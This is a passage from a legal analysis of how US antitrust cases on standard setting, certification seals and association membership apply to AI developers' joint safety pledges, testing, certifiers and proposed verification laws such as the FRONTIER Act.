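| Required procedures | Openness, balance, due process, appeals and consensus | None of these |
| What the first notice discloses | The body's name, main office and standards work | Every party, and the venture's nature and aims |
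| When it must file again to stay protected | When it adds or significantly changes standards work | When its membership or activities change |
| Main exclusions | Price setting, market division and needless exchange of commercial information | The same kinds of conduct, and most agreements about what the parties make or sell outside the venture |

MLCommons therefore has to keep its list of members up to date. In August 2025 it reported 23 new members and one departure, according to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2025), which calls MLCommons a "group research project". PRIA's *MLCommons Adds Worldwide Tech Pals, Bids Some Farewell* (2026) reports that it filed again on 29 January 2026. The National Fire Protection Association, whose members voted down plastic conduit in *Allied Tube*, also files under the Act.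 Its July 2026 update concerned its list of standards and committee activities.

A benchmark such as AILuminate probably falls within the research that MLCommons described in 2020, because it measures how AI models behave. If so, members who work on it together can count on the rule of reason and single damages. But if the members agreed not to sell any model that scored below a certain mark, they could not rely on the notice in a lawsuit over that agreement. The law excludes agreements that restrict the "marketing, distribution, or provision" of the parties' products, with a few exceptions that do not apply here.

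Developers who want to work together on safety may find the joint-venture route more useful than the 2004 Act, because that route protects them directly and does not require a balanced committee. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes several kinds of cooperation, such as testing one another's models, exchanging safety incident reports and sharing computing power for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models in 2025. Two developers could file a notice within 90 days of signing a written agreement for joint research of this kind.

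An agreement to pause development would be much harder to protect. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) points out that the research law excludes agreements to restrict output. It proposes that Congress allow these agreements when they demonstrably reduce a risk, under a transparent and time-limited process. If Congress only removed the exclusion, developers who paused together could still lose in court, although they would be judged under the rule of reason and, after filing a notice, would face only single damages.

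## Schachar, Clamp-All and Wilk: recommending a standard and enforcing it together

AMTSO, the antivirus testing body in *NSS Labs*, had only adopted a voluntary standard, and Judge Freeman did not see how that made it part of a boycott. Three federal appeals courts had reached similar results in 1988 and 1989 in cases where an association gave its opinion of a product or procedure and left everyone free to ignore it. Courts have been much stricter with associations whose members agreed to act together on an opinion.

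### An eye operation called "experimental"

Radial keratotomy is an operation for short-sightedness in which a surgeon makes shallow cuts in the cornea to flatten it. American doctors began performing it in 1978. Two years later a federal advisory council called it experimental and asked doctors to show restraint until more research was done. The American Academy of Ophthalmology, the largest association of eye doctors, endorsed this view in a press release that urged patients, doctors and hospitals to be cautious. Eight ophthalmologists sued, alleging a conspiracy among the Academy's members. After a month-long trial, the jury found for the Academy.

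The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, thought there should never have been a trial. Judge Easterbrook wrote in *Ronald A. Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology, Inc.* (1989) that "There can be no restraint of trade without a restraint." The Academy had not forbidden its members to operate, disciplined those who did, or asked hospitals and insurers to obstruct them. One plaintiff performed 1,181 of the operations in 1982 and 1,314 the next year. The press release affected demand, but Easterbrook held that the plaintiffs had no right to customers' favour. Doctors who distrusted the operation were competing with those who offered it, and antitrust law does not require anyone to praise a competitor's product.

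As evidence of hostility, the plaintiffs also had the Academy president's admission of wanting to stop the operation's "proliferation". Easterbrook answered that hostility is illegal only if it harms competition, and that antitrust law does not require anyone to study a procedure before commenting on it. He added that even if the statement were false or misleading, the remedy would be "more speech". He hardly needed this last point, since a federal council had already used the same label.

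### Oil-well rods and pipe couplings

The other two cases concerned products. Consolidated Metal Products made sucker rods, which are part of the equipment that pumps oil from a well. Manufacturers normally forged each rod from a single piece of steel, but Consolidated threaded separate end pieces onto a steel shaft, which was cheaper. In 1981 it sold nearly 12 million feet of these rods without the monogram of the American Petroleum Institute (API), a certification mark that buyers valued. It applied for the mark that June. A subcommittee of rod users doubted the rods' tensile strength, and API took until April 1983 to revise its specification and grant a licence to use the mark. Consolidated sued a week later. By then the oil boom had collapsed, and the company went into receivership.

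In *Consolidated Metal Products Inc v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988), Judge Wisdom of the Fifth Circuit held that an unjustified refusal to certify a product does not by itself violate Section 1. An association may evaluate products and publish its opinions as long as it does not constrain others to follow them. Under the rule of reason, Consolidated needed evidence of a conspiracy and of harm to the market, and it had neither. The doubts about its rods had come from buyers, who had no motive to drive out a supplier. Wisdom also thought the market would correct a bad certifier, because customers who tried uncertified rods would gradually discover that the mark was of little use.

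Clamp-All made pipe couplings that performed better than those of its main competitors but had a list price four to five times as high. The competitors' trade association, the Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute, published a specification for its own type of coupling and persuaded standards bodies and plumbing authorities to refer to it. In *Clamp-all Corporation v. Cast Iron Soil Pipe Institute* (1988), Judge Breyer saw nothing unlawful in this, because the specification gave buyers a cheap way to check what they were getting. In his view, antitrust law encourages competitors to make information cheaper, even if Clamp-All lost sales as a result.

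Breyer's rule covers only legitimate standard setting. An association could still be liable if it coerced a standards body, conspired with one, or prevented competitors from seeking approval for their own products. It could also be liable for blocking a helpful standard by unfair means, and Clamp-All claimed this had happened at a society of sanitary engineers. A subcommittee there had recommended a standard with three performance levels, which suited Clamp-All. The institute urged its members to attend the next meeting, where they made up six of the sixteen people present. The subcommittee switched to a single level that both sides' couplings could meet, and the society eventually adopted no standard. Breyer considered this ordinary participation, unlike the use of hired voters in *Allied Tube*.

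### The boycott of chiropractors

Less than a year after *Schachar*, the same appeals court upheld a ruling against the American Medical Association (AMA). The AMA had set up a Committee on Quackery in 1963. An internal memo described the goal as the containment and "ultimately, the elimination" of chiropractic, which mainly treats back and joint problems by manipulation. In 1966 the AMA declared chiropractic an unscientific cult.

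That declaration alone would have resembled the Academy's press release. But the AMA's code of ethics also prohibited doctors from associating professionally with "unscientific practitioners". Together, the two made it unethical for a doctor to refer a patient to a chiropractor, X-ray a chiropractor's patient or teach at a chiropractic college. Four chiropractors sued in 1976, and the AMA dropped the rule in 1980. The AMA won the first trial, but the appeals court ordered another, and in 1987 a judge found the boycott unlawful.

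In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1990), Judge Manion upheld that finding under the rule of reason. AMA members received about half of all fees paid to health care providers. The boycott had interfered with patients' choices and raised chiropractors' costs, for example by forcing them to buy their own X-ray equipment. The AMA replied that patients cannot judge medical quality, and that they could learn which treatments were scientific from doctors' refusal to work with chiropractors. Manion called getting information to patients "a fine goal", but the AMA's economist had no study showing that patients had learned anything from the boycott.

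The court had also given the AMA a special "patient care" defence. To use it, the AMA had to prove that a genuine and reasonable concern for scientific method was its main motive, and that nothing less restrictive of competition would have met that concern. The trial judge accepted the motive. But the committee had seen evidence that chiropractors treated some problems, such as back injuries, better than doctors did, and the AMA offered no evidence that public education, which was all the Academy had relied on, would have been inadequate. AI developers should not count on a defence of this kind, because Manion noted that later Supreme Court decisions cast doubt on it.

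A hospital accreditation body avoided liability in the same case. It had adopted an ethics standard that the AMA had drafted, and losing accreditation would have been "devastating" for a hospital. But the trial judge found that the body had acted independently, partly because its board had not discussed chiropractic when it adopted the standard. This was a factual finding, and Manion thought the evidence might also have supported the opposite one. A standards body that adopts its largest member's text takes a risk if its records do not explain why.

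### The dentists who withheld X-rays

In the 1970s dental insurers asked dentists for patients' X-rays to check whether a cheaper treatment would do. The Indiana Dental Association, which included about 85 percent of the state's dentists, asked its members to sign a pledge not to send them, and many did. The association later became less keen because it feared antitrust liability, and in 1979 it accepted an FTC order to stop. By then some dentists had formed a separate group, the Indiana Federation of Dentists, with a "work rule" against sending X-rays. The federation had fewer than 100 members, but they included nearly all the dental specialists around Anderson and about two-thirds of the dentists around Lafayette.

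In *Federal Trade Commission v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the FTC's order against the federation. The Court declined to apply the per se rule but found the case easy under the rule of reason. Dentists would normally compete for patients by cooperating with the patients' insurers, and these dentists had agreed not to cooperate. Since insurers in the two areas had been unable to get the X-rays for years, the FTC did not have to define a market precisely or prove that patients had paid more.

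The federation argued that insurers would misread X-rays and refuse to pay for treatment that patients needed. The Court rejected this as the same argument the engineers had made in *Professional Engineers*, and noted that the federation had no evidence of harm to any patient. Even if the X-rays were useless, customers were entitled to find that out for themselves. Frontier developers would be in a similar position if they agreed not to show business customers detailed safety-test results because customers might misunderstand them.

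The associations that lost had used coercion, joint refusal or punishment. Coercion means pressing others to act against their own judgement, as the AMA did with its ethics rule. In a joint refusal, competitors agree to withhold something that each could have supplied. Punishment means penalising those who depart from the agreed line. An association can lose without doing all three. The Supreme Court condemned the dentists' joint refusal without discussing what happened to members who broke the rule. The AMA lost even though the trial judge accepted that its concern for science was genuine, and the Academy won despite its president's hostility, so sincerity does not explain the results.

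### Six steps from advice to enforcement

Suppose five leading developers conclude that nobody should release an AI model with strong hacking skills until an outside laboratory has tested it for 30 days. They could promote this recommendation in six increasingly forceful ways.

| Step | Have the five agreed to act? | Does it limit what anyone sells? | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the recommendation | No, only on the text | No | Low |
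| Adopt it separately | No | Yes, each developer limits itself | Low |
| Pledge together to follow it | Probably | Yes | Liability becomes plausible |
| Monitor one another | Yes | Yes | Substantial |
| Penalise members who depart from it | Yes | Yes | High |
| Have outsiders' computing power cut off | Yes | Yes, including outsiders | Very high, possibly per se |

Liability becomes plausible at the pledge, because that is where an agreement among competitors first meets a limit on what they sell.

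In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum introduced a series of technical reports on how to implement frontier AI safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will manage the most severe risks. One report covers the assessment of dangerous capabilities. *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes the Forum's work as identifying best practices and standards, supporting science and sharing information. Under *Schachar* and *Clamp-All*, the Forum's members run little antitrust risk by publishing such advice, provided they have no private understanding that everyone will follow it.

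Section 1 does not cover a developer's own decision to wait 30 days, even if it expects the others to do the same. In *Clamp-All*, Breyer found no agreement among pipe makers that had each copied the market leader's price list. A court can infer an agreement from parallel conduct if there is enough other evidence, so each developer should record its own reasons.

**Public pledges.** The risk of a pledge depends on what the companies promise. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to develop and publish safety frameworks. By April 2025, according to the Forum, 12 major developers had published one. California's SB 53 now requires the largest developers to do so, making part of the pledge a legal duty for them. A promise to publish gives customers more information, unlike the dentists' promise to withhold it.

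The Seoul commitments also include a more sensitive promise, not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company cannot keep the model's risks below thresholds the company sets itself. Because each company sets its own thresholds, the signatories have not agreed on a common limit. The five developers in the example would be agreeing on a common limit, because each would promise not to sell a finished model for 30 days. They could defend the delay under the rule of reason if testing made the models more useful or trustworthy to buyers. A plaintiff would call the delay an agreement to limit output and ask for the per se rule.

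A pending lawsuit may test how much a public pledge proves. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, AI users in Florida and California have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of publicly agreeing to slow their development. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promptly supported Amodei's September essay calling for a slower pace. OpenAI also disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks.

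The users will have to prove that the companies committed to one another to slow down, since agreeing with an essay is not such a commitment. What the companies said in private may matter more than the essay. The users cannot base liability on a joint request for government action, because Noerr-Pennington immunity covers it.

The bipartisan bill that Schnabel and Crane presented, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make some pledges of this kind safer by protecting coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI. The companies would have to notify the Department of Justice first and, if sued, prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address listed security risks.

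Each of the five companies would gain by releasing early while the others waited. In *Clamp-All*, Breyer described the same temptation among firms keeping prices high, which need a way to detect "chiselers" who secretly undercut them. If the five exchange test results and release dates to check on one another, they turn a loose promise into one they can rely on, and they also learn about competitors' plans. They would be legally safer if an independent auditor examined each company and published the results.

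The Forum's members have had an information-sharing agreement since March 2025, but it concerns threats and vulnerabilities. They appear to be cautious even about sharing that information. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, has testified that antitrust concerns kept members from discussing how to counter distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's outputs.

**Penalties.** A fine, or the loss of a benefit that members need, takes away their freedom to disagree. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may come close to imposing such penalties. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they plan a standards body without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body is modeled on FINRA, the self-regulator for American stockbrokers. FINRA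 can fine brokers and bar them from the industry, but it does so under federal law and the supervision of a federal agency. A private AI body that copied those powers would lack that legal backing.

A court might treat a professional association more leniently. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* argues that a court might apply the rule of reason to an ethics rule against building unsafe AI. The ethics rule would have to come from a professional body, correct a market failure and not directly affect price or output. This argument fits an association of engineers better than a group of five companies. It also concerns only which test applies, and the AMA lost even under the rule of reason.

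**Refusal of computing power.** In the last step, the five persuade cloud companies not to serve any developer that skips the 30-day test. In the dentists' case, the Supreme Court said it had generally reserved the per se rule for boycotts in which firms with market power press suppliers or customers not to deal with a competitor. This boycott would fit that description, and it would deny a frontier developer the computing power it needs to train a model.

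Steel distributors on the Texas Gulf Coast did something similar when they pressed steel mills to stop supplying a new competitor. An appeals court applied the per se rule and upheld a judgment of about $150 million (600 Camp, *Fifth Circuit affirms $150 million antitrust judgment. No kidding*, 2015). A cloud company that decides alone to refuse an unsafe customer has made no such agreement. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop models and also rent out computing power, so they would need to keep that decision separate from their talks with other developers.

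### When customers cannot ignore the advice

Advice from companies that dominate a market can be hard to refuse even if nobody enforces it. Consolidated Metal argued that API's mark was essential. Wisdom accepted that it was very important to buyers, but held that influencing buyers is not the same as coercing them. He distinguished *Hydrolevel*, in which many governments had adopted the boiler code as law. He also cited economic research suggesting that an industry writing its own legally binding quality standards will set them too high. He disagreed with one scholar's argument that unreasonable standards should be illegal per se even if purely advisory, but accepted that such standards can violate the rule of reason.

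The market is less likely to correct bad advice about frontier AI than bad advice about sucker rods. The doubts about Consolidated's rods came from buyers, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's six members all develop AI and none is a start-up. Oil companies could also try an uncertified rod and see whether it broke, but a bank may follow the leading developers' advice for years without learning whether a safeguard prevents rare, catastrophic misuse of a model, particularly if the victims are other people.

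Advice should still not be unlawful just because dominant developers gave it, since they may know most about the danger. A court should ask what they did besides publishing it. Suppose the Forum recommends that banks use only models whose developers have staff monitoring them around the clock, which a small developer cannot afford. The small developer has a weak case if banks read the report and stop using its models, or if an insurer decides on its own to require such monitoring. Its case is much stronger if the Forum's members agree to write the requirement into their cloud contracts, because the banks can then no longer ignore the advice.

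### Misleading advice

Easterbrook's remark about "more speech" does not make it safe to publish something misleading. In *Hydrolevel*, ASME had to pay for the misleading letter, although it no longer disputed that someone had violated the Sherman Act. In *Clamp-All*, Breyer considered whether the word "approved" might have fooled buyers into thinking the pipe institute had assessed every type of coupling. He rejected the claim for lack of evidence. The buyers were builders, plumbers and contractors, and Clamp-All's expert had not asked any ordinary users what they thought.

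Deception removes the usual justification for joint advice, which is that it informs buyers. But the plaintiff must still prove harm to competition, and courts can be demanding about that proof. The Texas Lawbook describes a later case in which a syringe maker lost an antitrust verdict based partly on its false advertising, and the Fifth Circuit rejected the verdict. A competitor may do better under false-advertising law, which does not require proof of harm to competition.

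Developers who write joint advice should therefore separate opinions from factual claims. They may call a new safeguard "experimental" if that is their honest view. If they write that it failed their tests, they need to have run the tests and should publish the method. If they assessed only their own safeguards, they should say so. The pipe institute stated in its specification that several types of coupling existed and that it covered only one, which helped defeat the claim that the institute had misled anyone.

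## The Radiant Burners case: seals of approval and certification of AI models

A certification mark is a seal by which a body declares that someone else's product meets its standard. Oil companies that disagreed with the American Petroleum Institute could still buy sucker rods without its mark. In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that its customers could not do the same with burners, because gas companies would not supply gas for a burner without the industry's seal. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a joint refusal of this kind was unlawful per se. AI certification could raise the same problem if insurers, cloud companies or governments deal only with developers that hold a certificate.

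### The burner that customers could not use

Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association tested burners for safety, utility and durability in its own laboratories and put a seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant submitted its burner twice without getting the seal. The company claimed its burner was safer and more efficient than approved ones, and just as durable.

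Radiant sued the association and ten of its members: six burner manufacturers, two pipeline companies and two gas utilities. It alleged that the association could decide arbitrarily because the tests had no objective standards and Radiant's competitors influenced them. The utilities then refused to supply gas for unapproved burners. Radiant Burners (1958) said in an amended complaint that the combination included practically all the franchised utilities.

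The trial judge dismissed the complaint, and the Seventh Circuit affirmed. It saw no boycott and thought the public had not been harmed, because Radiant had not shown that overall sales of gas burners had fallen appreciably or that buyers had lost a superior product.

The Supreme Court reversed in a four-page unsigned opinion, less than six weeks after hearing the case. It relied on *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale Stores* (1959), in which a small appliance shop in San Francisco alleged that a chain store next door had persuaded manufacturers not to supply the shop. The chain pointed out that hundreds of other shops sold the same brands, but the Court held this did not matter. By the same reasoning, Radiant did not have to show that the gas companies' refusal had harmed the wider public.

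The Court was ruling only on a complaint, so it assumed that Radiant's allegations were true. It relied on the alleged refusal to supply gas for Radiant's burners and did not decide whether unfair testing alone would have broken the law. On its reasoning, the refusal would have been unlawful even if the tests had been excellent, because Radiant could not sell its burners, "whatever may be their virtues", if buyers could not get gas for them. The case then returned to the trial court, and many more gas companies had become defendants by the time of *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. American Gas Association* (1962).

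### How the per se rule became narrower

A gas company has good reasons to care about its customers' burners, because a faulty one can cause an explosion, damage the company's pipes and expose it to lawsuits. The 1961 opinion did not allow this argument as a defense.

In 1985, the Supreme Court narrowed the per se rule against boycotts in a case about a buying cooperative that had expelled a member. It explained that the boycotts it had condemned per se generally involved companies, often dominant ones, that cut a competitor off from something it needed to compete and had no plausible argument that the refusal made the market more efficient. The Court took the same approach a year later in the Indiana dentists' case. But *Radiant Burners* remains good law. A footnote in *Allied Tube* cites it for the point that joint efforts to enforce a standard deserve closer scrutiny than an agreement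 on the standard's content.

Radiant might still win under the per se rule today. Gas utilities were local monopolies and burners are useless without gas, so the dispute would be about efficiency. If the tests were as arbitrary as Radiant alleged, the seal did not identify safer burners, and requiring it did not protect the utilities. If the association had applied a published carbon monoxide limit equally to everyone, a court would probably use the rule of reason, and Radiant would have a much weaker case.

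### Four acts with different risks

Suppose an association of AI developers offers a seal for coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software on a customer's computers. An agent gets the seal if it never reveals a stored password when tested on malicious web pages, and a start-up's agent fails this test.

This test carries little antitrust risk if a balanced committee chose it after hearing objections. The risk is greater if the members picked it because they knew the start-up's agent would fail.

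Running the test leaves more room for hidden favouritism, because an AI model can respond differently each time. Suppose the start-up's agent reveals a password once in every 5,000 attempts on average. It has about an 18 percent chance of failing a test of 1,000 attempts and an 86 percent chance of failing one of 10,000. A tester could therefore keep newcomers out by giving them more attempts to fail, without changing the standard. The association should fix the number of attempts in advance and use it for everyone.

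Under the sucker-rod case, withholding the seal from a developer does not by itself violate Section 1, even if the decision is a mistake. Some buyers may ignore the missing seal if they can see how well the developer's agent works.

It is much riskier for the members to make sales depend on the seal, for example by agreeing to keep agents without it off their cloud platforms. The Supreme Court condemned this act in *Radiant Burners*. Evidence about the other three acts still matters, because the members would have to explain how the seal makes customers safer, and unequal testing would undermine their explanation.

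### The trademark rule against selective refusal

Trademark law forbids certifiers to discriminate among products that meet their standard, which antitrust law generally does not. Under 15 U.S.C. § 1064, the owner of a certification mark can lose its registration if it "discriminately refuses to certify" a product that meets the standard, fails to control the use of the mark, or makes or sells the products it certifies. A leading laboratory therefore could not safely register a certification mark and put it on its own models. An association of laboratories could probably register one for its members' models, because the association itself does not sell them.

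Alaska owns a mark, "Alaska Grown", for farm products from the state, but has refused it to cannabis grown there because it fears losing federal funding. Rubin (2019), in *Missing the (Certification) Mark*, considers this motive reasonable but in conflict with federal trademark law. An AI certifier would have a similar problem if a model passed every test and the certifier still refused it because the developer planned to publish the trained parameters, even though the standard did not mention publication.

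This rule would not help the start-up much, because cancelling the registration would damage the seal without giving the start-up either the seal or compensation. Cancellation is also hard to win. In *American Angus Ass'n v. Sysco Corp* (1994), a federal judge rejected an attempt to cancel a cattle association's mark.

A certifier can also avoid the rule by writing a vague standard, because applicants then cannot prove that they met it. *The Unregulated Certification Mark*, a law review article, argues that certifiers' incentives can lead them to exclude products, sometimes anticompetitively, and that weak regulation makes this worse. It suggests combining procedural rules in trademark law with antitrust scrutiny. An AI certifier could adopt such procedures voluntarily by publishing the score a model needs to pass, giving written reasons for each refusal and having an independent person hear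 appeals.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had one. A company hires a certification body, since ISO and IEC do not issue certificates. The certification body examines the company's records, interviews staff and normally grants a certificate for three years, with yearly checks. National accreditation bodies can vet the certifiers, and a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), sets requirements for the certifiers.

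The certificate covers how an organization is managed, not whether a particular model is safe. An auditor checks, for instance, that the company assesses risks, assigns responsibility for them and corrects problems. The standard does not set a maximum rate of dangerous answers, so two certified developers could sell models with very different safeguards.

These certificates carry much less antitrust risk than the gas association's seal. Competing certifiers apply the standard, so a developer that one of them treats unfairly can go to another. But a group of dominant companies would have trouble justifying an agreement to shut out every developer without a certificate. They could not plausibly argue that an uncertified developer's model must be dangerous, because the auditor would not have tested the model.

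### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act and SB 813

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have the Department of Commerce license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess the biggest AI developers. A developer of frontier models would have to hire an IVO if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards were adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.

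Under the bill, each applicant for a licence would propose its own tests, and the Department would decide whether they were good enough. The Department would have to revoke a licence if the IVO's methods became obsolete or the IVO lost its independence from the AI industry. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises this approach for staying flexible as AI changes. Fathom, which supports independent verification, likes the combination of one public standard with competing verifiers.

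An unfavourable report would not automatically keep a model off the market. The IVO would recommend corrections, and the developer would have to publish the report with sensitive parts removed. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model by emergency order.

| | Gas association's seal, as alleged | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | FRONTIER Act assessment |
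|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the test | The association, under its members' influence | An international standards committee | Each verifier, with government approval |
| Who runs it | The association | Competing certifiers | Competing licensed verifiers |
| What happens after a failure | No seal | No certificate | Recommended corrections |
| Who can stop sales | Gas utilities, by refusing gas | Nobody, unless buyers insist on the certificate | The Secretary of Commerce |

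A developer could not recover antitrust damages for sales lost to an emergency order, as with the refused permits in *Sessions*. Private agreements would not have this protection, because the bill contains no antitrust exemption. The bill does give IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits over losses that result when a catastrophic risk materialises. That immunity would not cover a suit by a developer that lost customers because an IVO had conspired with a competitor to write a biased report.

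Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that they took it from a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no action on the bill beyond its referral to two committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. The bill was still a proposal in late November.

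California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, was an earlier attempt at private verification under state supervision. In its original form, it would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The certificate would have been commercially valuable because developers without one would have faced greater legal risk than their certified competitors. As of 3 August, Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) did not list SB 813 among enacted state laws.

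The tracker did list new laws in Illinois and Virginia. Illinois requires third-party audits, while Virginia's law concerns IVOs but imposes no requirements, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new audit duties on developers. Under Trahan's summary of 19 November, more protective state laws would stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

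### When buyers insist on a certificate

A hospital may decide on its own to buy only from certified developers, and this may strengthen competition by rewarding those that invest in safety. But if most large buyers make the same decision, a refusal to certify can hurt a developer as much as a boycott would. The certifier then has more power over the market, and a plaintiff can more easily show that an unfair refusal harmed competition.

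Federal law exempts much of the insurance business from antitrust law where states regulate it, but the exemption does not cover boycotts. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the Supreme Court distinguished a boycott from an agreement on the terms of a particular kind of policy. Insurers that jointly required developers to have a certificate for AI liability cover might therefore keep the exemption. They would probably lose it if they also refused to insure a developer's buildings until it got the certificate.

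Computing power from cloud providers is the closest equivalent to gas in *Radiant Burners*, because a developer needs it to run its model for customers. A provider could reasonably demand a security certificate from a developer whose agents might attack other customers on the same network, but it should also accept equivalent evidence. If the main providers agreed with leading laboratories to require a seal that the laboratories controlled, an excluded developer would have a case much like Radiant's. That case would be harder to prove if the developer could rent from other providers or run its own data centre.

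Public authorities can make a private seal compulsory. US building codes, for example, require fire shutters certified to the UL 10B standard (Tushnet, 2026, *Challenge to whether certification agency did its job*). If a state passed a similar law for AI, Noerr-Pennington immunity would cover the companies that lobbied for it. It would probably not cover a certifier that conspired with competitors to refuse a qualified developer, because the refusal would be the certifier's own decision. The FRONTIER Act would let states keep setting rules for the AI they buy, so a state could still require a certificate from its suppliers even if it could not require one from every developer.

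### When the firms that wrote the standard pay the certifier

Certifiers usually charge the companies they assess, and this does not violate antitrust law. It is more troubling when a few companies write the standard and also provide most of the certifier's income. Suppose a certifier earns $40 million a year, including $6.4 million from each of the five laboratories that wrote its standard and $500,000 from a start-up. The certifier could lose 16 percent of its income by offending one of the laboratories, but just over 1 percent by offending the start-up.

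These figures would show why the certifier might favour the laboratories, but they would not prove a conspiracy. For that, the start-up would need further evidence, such as emails in which a laboratory asked for a harsher test of the start-up's agent or threatened to withdraw funding. The best defence would be records showing that the certifier tested every agent the same way.

The favouritism could also be leniency towards the laboratories. Competitors may struggle to challenge a certificate that a careless certifier gave to someone else. In March 2026 a federal court in New York decided a false-advertising case between two fire-shutter sellers. According to Tushnet, a plaintiff cannot disprove an advertising claim based on certification by questioning whether the certifier did its job.

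The FRONTIER Act deals with only part of this problem. For the yearly audit of whether a large developer follows its own safety framework, the bill prohibits payment that depends on the result and bars the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other. It leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Department of Commerce. Developers would choose which IVO to hire, and probably only a handful would be large enough to need one, so losing a single client could be very costly for an IVO. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but thinks it still lacks truly independent verification.

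Competition between certifiers makes it harder for any one of them to exclude a developer, but it also lets developers look for the most lenient one. A single certifier would prevent this but would become a gatekeeper like the gas association. The better solution is to keep several certifiers but not let developers choose among them. A public agency could assign a certifier to each developer at random and collect fees at a published rate. The same method would suit the outside auditors that six companies have promised to hire under the White House accord. Without a law, though, competing developers would have to agree to use it, and they should let the agency set the fees so that they do not fix the price of auditing.

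## The Northwest Stationers case: refusing a rival membership of a safety body

An association can also hurt a competitor by excluding it, if members receive something that outsiders cannot get. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery & Printing Co.* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the per se rule against boycotts. It held that such an exclusion is unlawful per se only if the excluded company first shows that the group has market power or controls something rivals need to compete.

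### An expulsion without a hearing

Northwest was a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office supply retailers. According to the opinion, published by Justia, non-members could buy from it at the same prices as members. But each year Northwest paid its profits to members as a percentage rebate on their purchases, so members ended up paying less.

Pacific Stationery, a member since 1958, sold supplies both retail and wholesale. In 1974 Northwest adopted a bylaw that prohibited members from doing both, though a grandfather clause protected Pacific. Pacific's new owners did not officially tell Northwest's directors when they took over in 1977, apparently breaking another bylaw. In 1978 the members voted to expel Pacific without notice, explanation or a hearing. Northwest later said the reason was the unreported change of ownership, but Pacific said it was the wholesale business.

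In its last year as a member, Pacific received about $10,000 in rebates and had total sales of $7.6 million. It based its lawsuit on the lack of a hearing and offered no evidence about Northwest's position in the market. The trial judge applied the rule of reason and found no harm to competition. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the expulsion was unlawful per se because Northwest had no procedural safeguards.

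The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, with two justices taking no part. Justice Brennan wrote that such cooperatives help small shops compete with large ones by buying and storing goods together, and that they need rules to function. A rule about disclosing changes of ownership, for instance, may help a cooperative check whether its members can pay their bills. The Court therefore would not assume that expelling a member almost always harms competition. Without evidence that a cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something essential, courts should use the rule of reason. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to review the trial judge's decision, without declaring this expulsion lawful.

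Two footnotes limit the ruling. A group that still deals with an outsider, but on worse terms, may violate the per se rule if those terms put the outsider at a severe disadvantage. And if the stated reason for an expulsion is a pretext, a court applying the rule of reason may infer that the group meant to harm competition.

### The news agency and the stock exchange

Brennan contrasted Northwest with groups that dominated their markets and controlled something vital. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), members of a news agency denied other newspapers important sources of news. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Exchange ordered its members to remove their private telephone lines to a nonmember broker-dealer. The broker-dealer faced ruin without those lines, but Pacific could still buy from Northwest at the ordinary price.

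The broker-dealer in *Silver* had also received no notice, reasons or hearing, and the Ninth Circuit relied on that case when it ruled for Pacific. But *Silver* concerned an exemption from antitrust law. Cutting the broker-dealer's lines would normally have been unlawful per se, but Congress had told stock exchanges to regulate themselves. The Court reconciled the two laws by exempting the Exchange's self-regulation only when its procedures were fair. Northwest had no comparable exemption available, because the statute the Ninth Circuit relied on merely allowed cooperatives to pay rebates. If an expulsion is unlawful per se, Brennan wrote, "no amount of procedural protection would save it", and the lack of a hearing cannot make a lawful expulsion unlawful.

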